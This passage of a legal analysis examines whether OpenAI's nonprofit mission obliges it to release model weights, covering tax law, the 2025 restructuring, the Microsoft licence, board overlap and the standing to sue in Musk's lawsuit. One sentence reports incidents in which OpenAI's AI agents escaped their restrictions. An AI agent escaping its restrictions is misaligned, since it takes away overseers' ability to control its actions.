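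OpenAI instead kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model from June 2020. It gave three reasons for not open-sourcing its models: selling the technology would help pay for its research, small businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves, and controlling access would make it easier to respond to misuse.

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped publishing details such as model size, hardware, training data and training method. The "GPT-4 Technical Report" cites the "competitive landscape" and the "safety implications" of large models. Sutskever told The Verge that month that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more as models became more powerful.

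Altman changed his mind publicly in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open model. In an online question-and-answer session that Willison quotes, he said he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the company's highest priority.

In August 2025 OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it still performed worse than OpenAI's best closed model at the time and added little to the risk from other open models. A careful board should want to see this comparison. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI kept the designs, training data and methods behind its most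 advanced models secret.

On 29 October 2025, the day after the restructuring, OpenAI released two more open models under the same permissive licence. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as versions of gpt-oss that check messages against a safety policy the user has written. The company's main models have stayed closed. It announced GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and several other GPT-6 models by early November, and described none of them as open-weight.

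### How to tell a safety reason from a commercial one

OpenAI has usually had both kinds of reason, and outsiders can't easily tell which one determined its decision. But they can check whether its actions fit the safety reason.

One way to judge a decision to withhold technology is to check the evidence for it. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, the EFF criticised it for hinting at dangers without giving evidence, whether or not the decision was correct. OpenAI's explanation for Astra is much better supported, because it tested the model against a threshold it had set beforehand.

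What the developer keeps secret also matters. A criminal who wants GPT-4 to write a virus gains nothing from knowing how many chips OpenAI trained it on, but a competitor might gain a lot. Safety is a stronger reason to withhold the training method, which a reckless laboratory could use to build its own model. OpenAI withheld both for GPT-4, so safety can explain only part of its secrecy.

A genuine safety restriction should also end when the danger does. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for nine months, then published it. It has not published GPT-3's weights in more than six years. Anyone can now download far stronger models, so keeping GPT-3 private no longer protects people from whatever danger it posed in 2020. OpenAI may have a commercial reason for withholding it, or may see no point in publishing an obsolete model.

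Safety reasons for withholding a model are more convincing when the developer has nothing to sell. In 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, announced GROVER, a model similar to GPT-2. They did not release its large versions either, as OpenAI noted at the time. They were not selling access to GROVER, so their decision makes it more likely that people in the field really worried about such models.

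Commercial motives can also favour release. In October 2022 Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that it publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on ordinary computers, and do so before a rival such as Stability AI did. In the email, which Willison (2026) quotes from the evidence in Musk's lawsuit, he explained that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". A charity trying to spread AI's benefits widely would not normally want fewer people to release models. The gpt-oss licence had a commercial advantage too. GeekWire reported that it put the models outside Microsoft's exclusive rights, so Amazon could offer them to its customers.

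Keeping a model secret for commercial reasons does not automatically breach the directors' duty, because a charity may earn money for its mission. But the directors have to ask how much of the money will reach the mission. If keeping a model private made the company worth $1 billion more, the nonprofit's 26 per cent stake would gain about $260 million, leaving aside its warrant, and the other shareholders would get the rest. The nonprofit would also benefit if the company spent the extra revenue on useful research. The directors would have to weigh those gains against what the public would lose without the model.

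### Whether legal form predicts openness

If a public-spirited mission reliably led to openness, nonprofits would publish their models and ordinary companies would keep theirs private. The table compares some well-known developers as of late 2026. It is not a random sample, and it leaves out many companies that release some models and keep others private.

| Developer | Legal form | What it releases |
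|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Nonprofit, 501(c)(3) | Weights, code and training data for its Olmo language models |
| EleutherAI | Nonprofit research institute | Weights, code and training data for its main language models |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit | Paid access to its strongest models; open weights for gpt-oss and some specialised models |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Paid access to its Claude models; no open weights for them |
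| Google | Ordinary for-profit company | Paid access to Gemini; open weights for the smaller Gemma models |
| Amazon | Ordinary for-profit company | Open weights for Ergo; paid access to its Nova models |
| NVIDIA | Ordinary for-profit company | Open weights for its Nemotron models |
| Moonshot | For-profit startup in China | Open weights for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The two nonprofits do publish the most. They release the training data as well as the weights, which the companies in the table generally don't do for their language models. In June 2025, for instance, EleutherAI and its partners published the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and two models trained on it. Amazon has disclosed much less. Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gave the company no credit for disclosing where it got the licensed data for its earlier Nova models, because it had named only the New York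 Times.

Otherwise, legal form is a poor predictor of whether a developer releases its models. Moonshot, Amazon and NVIDIA have no charitable mission, yet they publish the weights of large models for anyone to download. NVIDIA (2026) also allows people to use its open models commercially and distribute their own versions. Two public benefit corporations, by contrast, mostly sell access to their models. The law requires their directors to balance the interests of the public and shareholders, but it does not require them to publish anything.

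Developers also change their release practices without changing their legal form. Amazon kept Nova's weights private but published Ergo's on 1 December 2026, and it was the same kind of company both times. OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights eight months after it created its capped-profit company, then kept GPT-3's private under the same structure. Ai2, now one of the most open developers, once held back the large versions of GROVER.

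How a developer makes its money seems to explain more. A company that sells access to a model loses customers if they can run an equally good one elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models will make AI a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. A company that sells something else may gain from giving a model away. NVIDIA sells chips, and the more people run models, the more chips they need. Amazon rents out computers, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) mentions that Amazon has optimised Ergo to run on chips it designed. Moonshot does sell access to its model, Kimi, but it is a newer company trying to win users from larger rivals, and free weights are good publicity.

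Ai2 and EleutherAI are funded mainly by gifts and grants, so they lose little revenue by publishing, and their funders may expect them to. They also train smaller models than the leading companies do, which makes misuse less of a worry. If either had to sell access to pay for a model that cost billions of dollars to train, it would have much the same reason as OpenAI to keep the weights private, and its tax exemption would not change that.

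## Tracing duties from the nonprofit to the company that holds the technology

OpenAI trains and sells its models through the company, so a duty that binds only the nonprofit does not automatically cover those models. A parent and its subsidiary are separate legal persons with their own property and obligations, even if the parent owns every share. The nonprofit's purpose clause can still affect a model if the nonprofit owns the technology, the company has made the same commitment in its own documents, or the nonprofit's directors can use their control to make the company act. Tax law has its own rule for deciding whether a subsidiary's research counts as its parent charity's.

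### Finding the owner of the code and weights

The first thing to establish is who employed the people who built the technology. Under US copyright law an employer ordinarily owns the code that its staff write as part of their jobs, and employment contracts at technology firms usually assign inventions to the employer as well. The original owner may have transferred its rights since then. Several records can help to trace them:

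- Schedule R of a nonprofit's annual return lists its related organisations, shows whether each is taxed as a partnership or a corporation, and reports certain transactions with them.
- The notes to audited accounts may describe a sale or licence of intellectual property to an affiliate.
- The US patent office keeps a searchable register of patent assignments.
- A model's licence or a service's terms of use should name the legal entity that grants the rights.

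Model weights are the hardest to trace. They aren't listed in any public register, and because it is uncertain whether copyright protects them, owning them may mean little more than holding the files and having the right to protect them as a trade secret.

OpenAI's staff moved to the company in 2019, and according to the court in Musk's lawsuit, nearly all the nonprofit's intellectual property went with them. The company or one of its subsidiaries therefore probably owns the weights of GPT-3 and every later model. Neither OpenAI's public description of its structure nor the 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General names the owner. The agreement refers to the intellectual property "of the NFP [the nonprofit] or the PBC as the case may be", so the nonprofit may still own some technology.

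A charity's obligations can survive a transfer, but they may then apply to different property. Suppose Northlake, the invented nonprofit laboratory, sells a model to its subsidiary for a fair price of $40 million. The subsidiary now owns the model, and Northlake must use the $40 million for its charitable purpose. If Northlake had given the model away, or sold it for $5 million, a court could try to recover the model or its value, especially since a subsidiary run by the same people would struggle to claim it didn't know the model was charitable property. For OpenAI, the equivalent question is whether the nonprofit received a fair stake in the company for what it contributed. If it did, its charitable property now consists mainly of shares.

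### The capped-profit company of 2019

OpenAI created the company in March 2019 as a limited partnership. The nonprofit controlled it by owning all of the general partner, the partner that manages the business. Investors and employees were limited partners, with a claim on profits but no right to run the business. OpenAI announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

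The company's contracts also put the mission before profit. The surviving example is OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company through which employees held interests in OpenAI. A notice on its cover stated that both the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", and that the business might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything. OpenAI had used almost the same notice for the original partnership in 2019.

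Delaware law lets the owners of a partnership or limited liability company rewrite the managers' duties by contract, so the notice probably had legal force. If the managers had published a valuable model because they believed this served the mission, an investor would have had little ground for complaint. But the notice did not require the managers to publish anything, and members of the public were not parties to the contract.

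The cap limited first-round investors' returns to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits would otherwise have been $3 billion, the nonprofit would have received the other $2 billion.

A cap that high takes effect only if the company is extraordinarily successful. If the $10 million bought a right to 1 per cent of the profits, the company would have to distribute $100 billion before that investor reached the cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had agreed to let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would reach about 619 times after ten years, and the same $10 million could return about $6.2 billion.

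The cap on investors' profits gave the nonprofit a claim to money but not to the technology. It indirectly helped the argument for openness, because once investors had reached the cap, further profit from keeping a model closed would have gone to the nonprofit.

### Microsoft's licence

A company can't freely publish technology if it has promised someone else exclusive rights to it. Microsoft has held rights to OpenAI's technology since 2019, so those rights have limited what OpenAI could release.

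In January 2025, Microsoft said its contract with OpenAI would last until 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). The contract let Microsoft use OpenAI's intellectual property, including its models, in products such as Copilot. It also made Microsoft the only cloud provider through which OpenAI could offer developers access to its models. The licence did not cover AGI. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, which left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell it.

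OpenAI gave up that reservation in the restructuring. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft's rights to models and products run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods were to end sooner, in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI. Those methods do not include model architecture, the code for running and fine-tuning models, or weights, so Microsoft keeps its rights to these for longer, including rights to weights that the public cannot download.

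According to the same announcement, OpenAI "is now able to release open weight models" that meet certain capability criteria, which it did not disclose. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract restricted such releases, but it can't have banned them completely, because OpenAI had published gpt-oss nearly three months before the announcement. The criteria could limit releases to weaker models, which would protect the value of Microsoft's licence.

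In April 2026 the two companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would keep its licence until 2032 but that the licence was no longer exclusive. OpenAI can therefore grant others the same rights, and would find it harder to argue that Microsoft's exclusivity prevents a release. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether the criteria for open-weight models still apply.

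### When tax law counts a subsidiary's research as the charity's

The publication test applies to research that a scientific organisation carries out. So whether it applied to GPT-4 depends partly on whether tax law treats the company's research as the nonprofit's. The answer is different for partnerships and corporations.

A partnership pays no income tax. Its partners are taxed on their shares of its income, and the IRS generally treats the partnership's activities as the partners' own when it assesses what an exempt organisation does. The main authority for this approach is Revenue Ruling 98-15, issued in 1998, which compares two nonprofit hospitals that each put all their operating assets into a joint venture with a for-profit company. Each venture was a limited liability company taxed as a partnership, so the IRS attributed the venture's activities to the hospital that had invested in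 it.

The first hospital appointed three of the venture's five directors, the governing documents required the directors to put charitable purposes ahead of the owners' financial interests, and the hospital kept its exemption. The second hospital shared control equally with its partner, under governing documents with no such requirement, and a subsidiary of the partner managed the venture. That hospital lost its exemption because it could not make sure the venture served charitable purposes.

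Courts have also looked at control. In *Redlands Surgical Services* (1999), the Tax Court denied an exemption to a nonprofit whose only activity was a share in a surgery partnership, because it had given up effective control to for-profit partners. Scholars have mostly questioned how much control the IRS demands, not the attribution itself. Law professor Nicholas Mirkay argued in *Relinquish Control!* (2005) that the IRS should stop insisting on control when a joint venture is only a small part of a charity's work.

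OpenAI's 2019 structure closely resembles that of the hospital that kept its exemption. The nonprofit controlled the venture, and the contract put the mission ahead of profit. OpenAI's lawyers very likely had the ruling in mind when they wrote the notice. But attribution also has a drawback, because if the company's work counted as the nonprofit's, so did the research that the company kept secret.

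Before October 2025 there was therefore a reasonable argument that the publication test applied to GPT-4, and that OpenAI's report on the model failed it. Apart from the doubt about which ground OpenAI's exemption rested on, the main difficulty with this argument is the company's structure. By 2023 OpenAI had placed several holding companies, including OAI Corporation, LLC, between the nonprofit and the operating business. A limited liability company can choose to be taxed as a corporation, and if OAI Corporation did, attribution to the nonprofit would normally have stopped there. Readers can check this in the nonprofit's Schedule R for each year.

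Even if the argument is right, the consequences would have been modest, because the nonprofit would have owed tax on its share of any profit from the secret research, and the company was losing money. The IRS could also have challenged the nonprofit's tax exemption, but there is no sign that it considered doing so.

The company is now a corporation, and tax law generally treats a corporation as separate from its owners. The Supreme Court held in *Moline Properties* (1943) that a corporation that does real business is a taxpayer distinct from its owner. In a mid-1980s memorandum, the IRS's lawyers applied this idea to charities and concluded that a subsidiary's activities ordinarily do not count as the parent's unless clear and convincing evidence shows that the subsidiary is an arm or agent of the parent. They look, for example, at whether the parent runs the subsidiary from day to day.

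OpenAI's company has its own managers and thousands of staff, so an IRS examiner would struggle to show that it is an arm of the nonprofit. The two boards share many directors, which makes the separation less convincing but probably doesn't change the result. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about liability for pollution, the Supreme Court noted that courts generally presume shared directors are acting for the subsidiary when they make its decisions.

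Since October 2025, then, the publication test has almost certainly not applied to the research behind the company's new models. The IRS would judge the nonprofit by what it does itself, which is mainly to make grants and oversee the company. It can receive dividends from the company without paying tax on them. (Royalties and interest from a subsidiary are less favourably treated, because a special rule can tax such payments when a charity controls the payer.)

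Older technology may be an exception. Under the rule on retained patents, copyrights, processes and formulae, a scientific organisation must make these available if it keeps control of them "directly or indirectly". Moving inventions to a controlled subsidiary could count as indirect control. But the rule covers only what results from the organisation's own research, so it would apply more easily to software the nonprofit wrote before 2019, such as the program that played Dota 2, than to anything the company has built since, such as GPT-6.

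### What the nonprofit gained and lost in 2025

Investors had pressed OpenAI to change the capped-profit structure. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion. According to the Fletcher School, that money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional for-profit business. OpenAI first proposed a company that the nonprofit would not control. After objections from the two attorneys general and many outside critics, it agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control.

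The nonprofit gave up its right to profits above the caps. In return it received 26 per cent of the company's ordinary shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion, and a warrant. The warrant entitles it to more shares after 15 years if the share price has risen more than tenfold. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

OpenAI has kept private the figures needed to judge whether this was a good exchange. Suppose that investors and employees could together have received $1 trillion before reaching their caps. This example leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's small ordinary stake in the old company. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received nothing from the first $1 trillion of profit and everything after that. Under the new terms, it receives 26 per cent of all profit, which is more than before until total profits reach about $1.35 trillion, and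 less after that. If profits reached $2 trillion, it would receive $520 billion, compared with $1 trillion under the old terms.

The percentages have probably changed since the closing, and the nonprofit may well hold less than 26 per cent today. According to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment and held roughly 5 per cent of the company. New investment on that scale normally dilutes existing shareholders.

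The nonprofit controls the company regardless of that percentage. It holds a special class of shares, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or to sell a material part of its assets, so it could not sell its main technology to another firm without it. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

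Other shareholders also have some power over directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites the company's certificate, which lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove a director, though other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At closing, these other shareholders held 74 per cent of the shares. If the nonprofit opposed a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to support it, so Microsoft alone could block it by siding with the nonprofit. If the removal succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. It would therefore be hard for other shareholders to punish a director for favouring openness, though it becomes easier as the nonprofit's stake shrinks.

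### What the company's directors owe by default

Delaware's statute requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate. The statute does not rank the three. If directors are informed and have no personal interest in the decision, a court will overturn it only if no person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved it.

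The old contracts had put the mission first in every decision. Not For Private Gain warned in a May 2025 letter that the new directors would not have to put the mission first unless the certificate required it. The final certificate requires it only on safety and security, and directors balance interests in the usual way on other matters.

Suppose the company's directors are deciding whether to publish the weights of an old model. Publication would help universities but cost the company $200 million in sales. The directors could lawfully decide either way. The managers could have done the same before 2025, because they could have argued that the $200 million would pay for research that served the mission. Directors can now treat the shareholders' loss as a reason in itself.

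The company's stated mission must be identical to the nonprofit's. If "mission" includes the sentence in the nonprofit's certificate about seeking to distribute the technology, the company has in effect made the same commitment. That commitment would not require it to release its model weights openly, since selling access is a form of distribution.

### The California and Delaware commitments

The two attorneys general made their agreement not to object conditional on a set of commitments. Several of them concern the release of technology:

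| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | Directors may not publish a dangerous model because it would be profitable |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions or halt a release, even if the risk is below OpenAI's own threshold | The committee can prevent a release |
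| Access to technology | The company must give the nonprofit the research, models and staff time it reasonably needs, free of charge | The nonprofit can use the technology, but access must preserve its value |
| Charter | The company must publish the Charter and use its principles | The Charter predicts less publication of research in general and more sharing of safety research |
| Purpose clause | The nonprofit's board must see that the nonprofit carries out its charitable purpose | The nonprofit must still seek to distribute technology "when applicable" |

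The California memorandum contains no term on open source, model weights or the publication of research. None of the eight commitments that the Delaware Department of Justice listed when it announced its decision covers those subjects either. The attorneys general had considerable bargaining power and more than a year to review the restructuring, so this was an obvious time to insist on open release if they believed the nonprofit's purpose required it. The omission suggests that neither office considered openness essential to the mission, but it doesn't prove that no duty exists, because California reserved all its rights.

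The committee can halt a release but cannot order one. Even if the committee decided that publishing GPT-3's weights would be perfectly safe, the company's board could keep them private for commercial reasons. The nonprofit's board could then appoint directors who favoured publication, but that would be slow and drastic, and the new directors would still have to balance the shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

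The rule on safety decisions might occasionally favour openness. For example, the company might discover a method that makes models much harder to misuse and that its rivals would benefit from learning. Whether to publish the method is arguably a safety question. If so, directors may consider only whether publication serves the mission, and they may not keep the method secret to preserve a commercial advantage. The Charter's commitment to share safety research supports the same conclusion. Most critics want a broader release, but the commitments provide the strongest support for releasing this kind of safety research.

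Under the access clause, the nonprofit's board decides any disagreement with the company about what the nonprofit reasonably needs. The nonprofit could ask for a copy of a model's weights to use in its own medical research, for example. It would have a weaker case for publishing the weights of a leading model, because California's version of the clause requires that any access to intellectual property be designed to preserve its value, and publication would destroy much of that value. The case would be better for an obsolete model, which would have little value left to preserve.

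### Whether the nonprofit's board can act independently

These powers depend on directors being willing to use them against the company's commercial interests. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven current directors also sit on the company's board, including Altman, the company's chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards.

The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Both can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second director who served only the nonprofit. His appointment satisfies Delaware's condition. California's agreement instead calls for one "current" director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only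 the nonprofit. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, Christiano does not count, although the number of separate directors is the same on either reading.

Other recent appointments have increased the overlap. The OpenAI Foundation appointed David Vélez, the founder of Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the bank BNY, to both boards at once.

The nonprofit seems to have had the legal power to control the company but been unable to use it when employees and investors objected. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, which is about the strongest action a parent organization can take. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)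 that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The dismissal makes that claim slightly too strong, but a board that tried to publish a valuable model against the wishes of employees and investors might meet the same resistance.

Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation argued in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that largely overlapping boards do not suggest independent decision-making. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that even conscientious directors would find it hard to separate their two roles. If directors are mainly loyal to the company, the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove them is of very little use.

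OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. This is reasonable for many decisions, since two entirely separate boards might duplicate work or deadlock, and the nonprofit's directors can oversee the company better if they know its business. The argument is weaker when the mission and commercial success conflict, as they may over releasing a model. The California agreement requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their duties, but the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

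The nonprofit's wealth intensifies the conflict. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes. This included about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The nonprofit had started the year with about $14 million and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets.

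The nonprofit gave away about $41 million in 2025, and its grants have grown since then. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing, says it approved $1 billion in commitments over the most recent eight months of 2026. But almost all of its wealth depends on the company's share price. A 1 per cent fall in the value of its equity at the end of 2025 would have cost it $1.4 billion, about 34 times that year's grants. Even a director who served only the nonprofit, and cared only about its mission, would have to weigh that loss before supporting a release that might help competitors. The warrant gives the nonprofit another reason to protect the share price, because it pays out only if the price rises more than tenfold.

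Outsiders have few ways to check how the directors handle such conflicts. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that describes the Safety and Security Committee's powers, along with the terms of the warrant. The group also urged the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of the committee's decisions on important matters such as releasing a model. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's reporting, noted in September 2026 that Kolter had not commented publicly on recent incidents in which OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their restrictions.

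In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". California's attorney general gets more information than the public does. Members of the nonprofit's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter, but none of these meetings has to be public. The office also gets at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense.

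## Finding who can enforce a promise of openness

Very few people can sue a charity's directors for ignoring a promise of openness. The IRS and state attorneys general have their own enforcement powers. Anyone else needs standing to sue, and most people who would like OpenAI to publish its models don't have it. Elon Musk's lawsuit is the fullest test so far of whether a donor has standing.

### The IRS

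The IRS can audit an exempt organisation, tax it or revoke its exemption, but it can't order the organisation to publish anything. Anyone may report an organisation to the IRS on Form 13909, but the agency doesn't have to investigate, and taxpayer confidentiality rules generally stop it from telling the complainant what it found.

Outsiders can seldom use the courts to make the IRS act. In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), poor patients sued over an IRS ruling that let hospitals qualify as charities while offering them little beyond emergency care. The Supreme Court held that they had no standing, because nobody could tell whether a stricter tax rule would have led the hospitals to treat them. A researcher who wanted a model's weights would have the same problem, because a laboratory that lost its exemption could pay the tax and keep the weights private.

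### Attorneys general

State attorneys general have the widest powers. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lets the attorney general sue to stop a breach of a charitable trust, correct it or recover damages for it. If a charity's certificate clearly required it to publish its models, the attorney general could ask a judge to order publication. OpenAI's certificate has only ever committed it to "seek to" open-source or distribute technology, so a more realistic order would require the board to properly consider release and record its reasons.

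Nobody can make an attorney general sue. Musk tried to add California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a co-plaintiff, and named him as a defendant when Bonta did not respond. Musk also applied to become a relator, a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission. The application failed, as OpenAI pointed out in its motion to end the case before trial.

OpenAI also argued that section 5142 covers only corporations formed in California, which would exclude a Delaware nonprofit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, mainly operated there and allegedly broke its duties there.

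### Directors and other insiders

Section 5142 also allows a charity's officers and directors to sue. They have a practical advantage over outsiders because they can read the board minutes and contracts that would show whether the charity ever considered release.

Directors can sue on a nonprofit's behalf only if they hold office when they file. Musk and Shivon Zilis, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023, tried to bring a self-dealing claim for the nonprofit. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that neither could, because they were no longer members of the corporation. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), California's supreme court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the case after losing the seat, so a board can't end a lawsuit by voting out the director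 who filed it.

A director of OpenAI's nonprofit who thought it had neglected its commitment to distribute technology could therefore have standing to sue, at least on Judge Gonzalez Rogers's view that California's rules apply. Such a lawsuit seems unlikely while most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The directors' known interventions have also delayed the release of models. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes Zico Kolter's testimony that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay.

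### Members of the public

The nonprofit's mission to benefit all of humanity doesn't give everyone a right to sue. California's leading case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which a minority of a college's trustees objected to its plan to switch from teaching osteopathy to teaching conventional medicine. The state's supreme court let them sue, although until then only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. It extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust but not to the general public, because it feared that anyone with a grievance could otherwise harass a charity with lawsuits. Federal courts also require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete injury, and lacking a model that everyone else also lacks probably doesn't count.

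A smaller group might have a better chance of enforcing a promise. If Northlake, the invented nonprofit laboratory, had promised in writing to give its diagnostic model to twelve named clinics, those clinics would have a much stronger claim to a special interest than a programmer who wanted a copy. They might also have a contract with Northlake.

Customers can sometimes sue under consumer law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids misleading business practices, but private plaintiffs can sue only if they lost money or property because of them. Someone who bought a subscription because an advertisement promised open weights might get a refund. A court could also order the company to stop advertising openness, but the company could comply without publishing the model.

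People who already have an open model are in a better position. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss has a licence to use it, and OpenAI can't cancel that licence just because it later prefers secrecy, but the licence doesn't entitle them to the next model.

### Donors and restricted gifts

A donor who gives money without conditions usually has no say in how the charity spends it. A donor who restricts a gift to a particular use may be able to enforce the restriction, but the law is unsettled. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts did not allow a settlor (the person who creates a trust) to sue on that basis alone, but the third edition does.

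California courts had already moved some way in that direction. In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a donor paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. The gift agreement set conditions for the post and required the gift to go to another medical school if the university failed to meet them. The donor complained that the university had not appointed a qualified person. An appeals court let the donor sue, even though the attorney general could also have sued.

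The gift to the university had written conditions. Musk's gifts to OpenAI did not, which is why his lawsuit was so much harder.

### Musk's gifts and OpenAI's reply

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024. He asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research and technology available to the public, which is as close as anyone has come to asking a judge to enforce OpenAI's openness directly. He withdrew the lawsuit on 11 June, the day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it.

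Musk filed a new suit in federal court on 5 August 2024 and made 26 claims in all, many of which the judge dismissed. In October 2025 he dropped the claim that he and OpenAI had an implied contract. Contract law lets a court order a party to do what it promised, so he gave up one of the more direct ways to get a court to order OpenAI to release its technology.

His main remaining claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given about $38 million on two terms, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. According to the January 2026 ruling on FindLaw, he gave $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and another $12.7 million for office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. That was a little over a quarter of all the donations OpenAI reported for those years. (In her March 2025 order, before the parties had exchanged evidence, the judge put the figure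 at more than $44 million.)

OpenAI replied that the gifts were unrestricted. It argued that the terms Musk described only repeated its own public statements about its mission, which apply to every donor's money. Musk had also donated Tesla cars for four employees he named. That gift was arguably restricted, and OpenAI gave the cars to those employees.

OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not paid it the cash directly. At first he gave to YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose sponsor legally owns the money. The donor takes an immediate tax deduction and advises the sponsor where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had given up every legal interest in the money before OpenAI received it, so any trust would belong to those intermediaries.

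Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor sued the sponsor of his own account over its fees. Musk was instead suing the charity that ultimately received his money, and no one had identified a time when an intermediary refused to send the money where he asked. She reasoned that many charitable trusts would become harder to enforce if donors lost standing by using an intermediary.

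OpenAI argued that no court had let a donor to such a fund sue the final recipient in this way. That makes the ruling important for donors but vulnerable, because it is a trial judge's reading of state law, which no other court has to follow. OpenAI also had a reasonable argument that California still requires a donor to keep a right to get the property back, and Musk admitted he had no such right.

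### What the judge decided about open source

In the March 2025 order, the judge considered Musk's request for an injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business or transferring important assets, including intellectual property, while the case continued. Musk did not ask her to make OpenAI publish anything.

The emails she weighed were mostly about whether OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. In September 2017, for example, Musk told his co-founders either to start something of their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The email most relevant to openness was from April 2016, when Musk wrote that he wanted AI's power to be "widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person". A company could try to distribute that power by selling cheap access to a model, without releasing the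 model itself.

No contract or gift document set out any conditions. Some evidence also suggested that Musk himself had considered making OpenAI a for-profit business. The judge called his chance of proving a trust a "toss-up" and refused the injunction, but she thought the question deserved an early trial.

The judge mentioned open source only twice in that order, and did not decide whether it was a term of Musk's gifts. She mentioned it once when discussing his reasons for starting xAI, his own AI company, and again when quoting OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. There she accepted that an injunction would benefit the public if a transfer to a for-profit company put OpenAI's aims at risk.

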